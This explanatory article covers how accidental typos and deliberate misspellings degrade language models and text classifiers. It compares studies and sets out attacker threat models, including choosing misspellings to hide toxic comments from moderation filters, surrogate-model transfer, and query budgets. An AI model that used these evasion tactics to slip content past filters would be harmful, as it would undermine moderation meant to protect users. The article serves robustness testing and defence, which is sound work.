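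Deliberate respellings can be part of an attack or of ordinary use. "Suic1de" is part of an attack if its author wants to avoid a filter. "Sooo good" is ordinary writing and belongs in the average for ordinary use, although a generator of typing errors would probably not produce it.

### How many failures accidents cause

The expected number of failures per message is a sum over all the typos that could occur in it:

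expected failures = sum of (probability of each typo × chance that this typo makes the model fail).

In an invented example, every message has 20 words and people mistype 2% of words. About 33% of messages (1 − 0.98²⁰) then have at least one typo, and the average message has 0.4 typos. We also assume that one typo in 100 is fatal, meaning that the model fails on a message it would otherwise have handled correctly. Typos would then cause failures in 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.4% of messages, or 4,000 in a million.

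Any particular fatal typo is far less likely. Suppose "terribke" is fatal in one review. The writer has to mistype that word (a chance of 0.02), hit a wrong key instead of making some other error (0.3), do so on the seventh of eight letters (1/8), and hit k, one of about five neighboring keys (1/5). Multiplying these gives 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700. An attack program that tries every wrong key will always find "terribke".

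A model that gets 5% of clean messages wrong already fails on 50,000 in a million, so the 4,000 failures from typos would add less than a tenth to that. But the 4,000 figure is sensitive to both assumptions. Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers left errors in roughly 7% of their words, and using that rate would raise the number of failures to about 14,000.

The share of fatal typos varies even more, because it depends on which words contain them. One test in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* used mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the words needed for the answer lowered accuracy by 21.0 points on average across four models. Swapping letters in an irrelevant passage of the same length lowered it by 2.5 points, a change that could be due to chance.

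### What realistic errors do to models

Belinkov and Bisk (2017) made an early comparison of human and simulated errors in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and from texts by language learners, then replaced every word for which they had a misspelling, picking one at random if they had several. In a separate test, they replaced one letter in each word with a letter from a neighboring key. The table gives BLEU scores for a program that builds each word's representation from its characters.

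| Translation into English from | No errors | Human errors | One wrong key per word | Words with a human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.5 | 17.4 | 8.3 | 41% |
| German | 34.8 | 14.0 | 6.4 | 40% |
| Czech | 26.0 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 51% |

Human errors did less damage, but they also affected only about half as many words, so the scores don't show that a human error is milder than a wrong key. The method was also as likely to pick a rare misspelling as a common one, so it doesn't follow the frequencies in the formula. Many of the errors weren't slips of the finger. The French collection consisted largely of wrong accents, confused homophones and incorrect verb endings.

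A second experiment by Belinkov and Bisk is better evidence that simulated typos are a poor substitute for human errors. Training a simpler French translation program on text with simulated wrong-key typos raised its score on human errors only from 12.6 to 13.2, while training it on human errors raised the score to 27.5. Part of the larger gain may come from memorizing particular misspellings, since the training and test errors came from the same collection.

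These translation programs are now obsolete, but it is still unclear how well simulated errors match human ones. Zhao and colleagues studied this question with gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google chat model from 2025. They added three kinds of errors to mathematics problems in English, German, French and Hindi: typos from MulTypo, their keyboard-aware generator; typos from a generator that ignores keyboard layout; and errors from Wikipedia's edit history. The table shows the model's accuracy.

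| Words with an error | Layout-blind typos | Keyboard-aware typos | Wikipedia errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 42.7% | 36.2% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 38.8% | 16.4% |

When 10% of the words had errors, the two more realistic conditions gave almost the same result, and both did less harm than layout-blind typos. When 70% had errors, the Wikipedia errors were nearly as harmful as the layout-blind typos. The 10% results are the most relevant to ordinary use, since few people misspell most of their words.

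In Zhao and colleagues' tests of five tasks at three error rates, the model did best with MulTypo's typos in 12 of 15 comparisons. Its MulTypo score fell between its scores in the other two conditions only twice, which doesn't support their conclusion that MulTypo's effects generally lie between those of the other two. A test with MulTypo may therefore underestimate the harm from human errors. However, the Wikipedia collection also includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, and no model could be expected to recover the original word from those.

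Some of these gaps may arise from changes to numbers. MulTypo never alters digits or number words such as "three", because doing so could change the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues say that the layout-blind generator makes the same four kinds of edit without the keyboard rules, but not whether it also leaves numbers alone. Their software package, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, has a setting that turns number protection on or off. If the layout-blind typos did alter numbers, the gap would be largest for mathematics problems, as it was. At the 70% rate, it was 26.8 points for mathematics but only 2.5 points for a task that involves judging how two sentences relate. This doesn't prove that numbers were the cause, because multi-step problem solving may also be more sensitive to ordinary typos.

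The risk also depends on the language. With typos in 10% of the words, the average score of the Gemma models rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell in Russian, from 57.3 to 50.5. The Qwen models lost 17.5% of their score in Bengali and 5.6% in English. An average taken mainly from English messages would hide most of the risk to people who write in Bengali.

### Typing and dictation

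*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (August 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how much each kind of typing error lowers accuracy. Hu, Segura and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. They altered the words in each question but not the numbers. The table shows how much accuracy fell relative to accuracy on clean questions, averaged over six benchmarks.

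| Typing error | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Any letter replaced by a random one | 5.9% |
| Neighboring key instead of the right one | 5.0% |
| Two neighboring letters swapped | 2.8% |
| Neighboring key in addition to the right one | 2.1% |
| Letter doubled | 1.4% |
| Space left out | 0.9% |

The most harmful errors replace a letter, and the others keep all the original letters. Keyboard layout made only a small difference. A wrong neighboring key caused a drop of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a random letter. The list doesn't include omitted letters, a common human error, so it can't give a complete estimate for ordinary typing.

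When the researchers varied the number of typos, accuracy stayed about the same until roughly 12% of words contained one, then fell quickly. Making three edits per word in 20% of words did about twice as much harm as making one edit per word in 50%. A model can often work out a word with one wrong letter from its context, but it may not be able to work out a word with three. Based on these results, a typist who leaves errors in 7% of words would reduce the model's accuracy very little.

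Versions of the questions that imitated speech or cleaned-up dictation lowered accuracy by a relative 9.7% on average, compared with 3.0% for typing errors. The largest drop, 24.1%, came from imitating a dictation tool that compresses what the user said. A language model wrote the "spoken" text, so these figures don't include the effect of mistakes that speech recognition makes with real voices.

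*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* tested only single questions, with no tools or further conversation, even though its title refers to agents. It also warns against treating its figures as estimates for the strongest commercial models. An agent that carries out a task could do more damage after misreading a request, or it could notice the problem and ask for clarification.

### Newer and larger models

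The best evidence on a recent commercial model is less reassuring. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* also tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, with typos in 10% of the words. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | No typos | Neighboring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
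| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points to neighboring-key errors with reasoning off, more than GPT-4o lost, and 14.7 points with high reasoning. In the keyboard and voice study, by contrast, reasoning removed most of the harm. On mathematics problems, it cut Qwen3-8B's loss from neighboring-key errors from 6.8 points to 1.8 and eliminated its loss from random letters.

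One possible explanation is that only the second study protected numbers, which a model can't recover by careful reasoning once they are mistyped. In the first study, swapping letters or digits turned 77% of right answers wrong when a swap hit a number, and 33% when none did. This difference between the studies might also explain why swaps hurt the small open models more than neighboring-key typos did on mathematics, whereas swaps did less harm in the study that protected numbers.

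But typos in numbers can't explain the whole conflict. A third of right answers turned wrong even when no swap affected a number, and several of the benchmarks aren't about mathematics. The tests also used different models and questions, and both comparisons of reasoning used small samples. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* is premature in telling users that a reasoning model will compensate for their typing errors.

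A test of accidental typos that leaves numbers unchanged misses part of the real risk, because people do mistype numbers. A test that changes them counts failures the model couldn't have avoided. Reporting failures from misspelled words separately from failures from mistyped numbers would solve this. A better model could reduce the first kind, but a mistyped price can be fixed only if the user is asked about it or rechecks it.

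The studies also disagree about the effect of low error rates, which matter most for ordinary users. On mathematics problems, the four small models in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* lost an average of 6.7 points when 5% of words contained a neighboring-key error, and there was no sign of a safe range at rates up to 12%. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from 2024, fell from 82.1% to 74.9% on exam questions when 5% of words had typos, but only to 68.8% when 75% did. More than half of the total loss had therefore occurred by the 5% rate, the reverse of the pattern in the keyboard and voice study.

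A larger or more accurate model isn't necessarily more robust to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean requests, but with typos it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost only 1.3 points. The typos were random letters from a single draw, so the exact ratio is uncertain. *LANTERN* (2026) found that robustness depended on both the model and the test, and two small Gemma models did better with typos on one set of exam questions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* found that errors within Korean syllable blocks lowered the accuracy of two much larger models.

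Correcting typos first doesn't reliably help. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighboring-key errors on reading questions, but made results worse with swapped letters. Asking the model to repair its own input reduced its accuracy on those questions from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage it needed to answer them.

When a misspelling is ambiguous, a model could ask the user what they meant. *Jais 3* (2026) describes 10,000 prompts prepared to teach an Arabic-centered model to do this. Its developers excluded misspellings with an obvious correction, such as "teh", and wanted the model to ask only when a wrong guess could mislead. They left these prompts out of the final training run but trained the model on other misspelled questions.

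### What attackers can do

In most attack research, the attacker starts with a text from a dataset and may make a few edits to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that such rules rarely match a real security problem. They ask researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge, number of tries and permitted inputs, and to name at least one real system where those rules apply. They mostly discuss images, but their five kinds of permitted input also fit text, and the last column gives examples with misspellings.

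| Permitted input | What the attacker must preserve | Example with text |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Nobody can tell the altered version from the original | An edit that even a proofreader misses |
| Content-preserving change | The content of a particular original | Reposting a banned text |
| Non-suspicious input | The appearance of a genuine input | A fake review that a moderator will read |
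| Content-constrained input | A certain message or function | Spam that must advertise a product |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Any text that makes the model fail |

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case for the first row. Spammers have a much more common aim, which is to deliver an advertisement in any text the recipient can understand. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier spam filter built to resist deliberate misspellings of typical spam words, because spammers were actually using such misspellings.

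A standard attack test can therefore be both easier and harder for the attacker than real use. The attacker may get gradients or thousands of queries that a spammer doesn't have, but may not be allowed to write a different sentence, as a spammer could.

The risk depends first on what an attacker can see. A person posting on a moderated website sees neither gradients nor scores, and may learn only whether the post stays up. That is enough to try another spelling, but it gives much less guidance than a confidence score would.

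The number of tries an attacker gets can matter just as much, since successful attacks on Jev typically took hundreds of queries. A website that suspends an account after the first banned post makes such an attack much harder, unless the attacker has many accounts.

Attackers can avoid that limit by practicing on a model of their own. Typos that Gan and colleagues found on a small open model also harmed larger ones, but typos found on Jev were much less effective elsewhere. An attacker who finds a spelling that works on the real target can use it in every message until someone updates the filter, whereas someone typing normally doesn't repeat a 1 in 6,700 typo on purpose.

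Fooling the model may achieve nothing if a person also checks the text. When a moderator reviews every post, a misspelled insult has to get past the moderator as well as the filter. But if people see the post only after the filter has approved it, an insult with an obvious misspelling can still do harm. Random misspellings hid few toxic comments from Perspective API, while deliberately chosen ones hid most of them, so this kind of attack is a real concern.

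Attackers may also have easier methods than searching for typos. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of designing a subtle sticker. With text, an attacker may similarly reword a message or put it in an image, as spammers have long done.

The simplest attack is to change nothing and hope that the model makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If a spam filter misses 1% of spam, a sender who submits 100,000 ordinary spam messages gets about 1,000 through. This is a serious objection to defenses that lower accuracy on clean text. For example, the robust encodings of Jones and colleagues lower clean accuracy by about ten points, which gives this attacker more errors to exploit.

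Even when the rules are realistic, a weak search can make a model look safe. Gilmer and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a model appears more robust against a more powerful attacker. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result means the stronger search missed attacks that work. For example, Gao and colleagues' gradient ranking did less damage than their best ranking based on confidence scores.

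### What a test should measure

Researchers could respond to the risks from adversarial and human typos by using worst-case tests for everything and treating the result as a safety margin. One reason to do this is that error frequencies change with new users and keyboards. Another is that a service with hundreds of millions of messages will eventually receive very rare typos. A search can find a typo that causes a dangerous failure before any user types it. For a system that controls money or medicine, a developer may reasonably want to fix that failure however unlikely it is.

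But a margin is useful only if we know the baseline it is measured from. If an unrestricted search breaks two models on every text, both have an attack success rate of 100%, even if accidental typos cause ten times as many failures in one as in the other. A failed search can also make a model seem more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defenses for image classifiers that later researchers showed to be less robust than first reported.

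The second approach is to copy real error frequencies. Doing so estimates what users will experience and lets us compare the harm from typos with the drawbacks of a defense. For example, a defense that lowers accuracy on clean text by ten percentage points to prevent a 0.4% failure rate makes the service worse for almost everyone.

Rare failures are hard to detect from averages. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 messages, a tester needs about 30,000 messages. Existing typo generators also leave out many human errors, and a single average can hide much higher risks for some languages or users. Most importantly, an attacker will not make typos at the same frequencies as ordinary users.

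The third position is that each test answers a different question, and it has the best support. Accident tests should use human errors at realistic rates, and attack tests should use a search that matches a plausible attacker. To choose between two models, a developer can then combine the results:

overall accuracy = (1 − share of attacks) × accuracy on ordinary messages + share of attacks × accuracy under attack.

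Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, argues there for this kind of balance. He considers it too optimistic to assume attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are. In one comparison of image classifiers, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they rarely are. Losing an important email to a spam filter is worse than receiving one more advertisement. A developer also often doesn't know the share of attacks, which may rise as soon as a method starts to work. In that case, it is more honest to give the two accuracies separately, along with the share of attacks at which the choice between models would change.

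Both kinds of test can also include errors that the developer didn't prepare for. Gilmer and colleagues suggest reserving some types of change for testing. For typos, a developer could train a model on wrong keys and swapped letters, then test it on omitted letters and stray spaces. Such a test would probably have exposed the weakness of the robust encodings, which worked well unless an attacker changed the first letter of a word.
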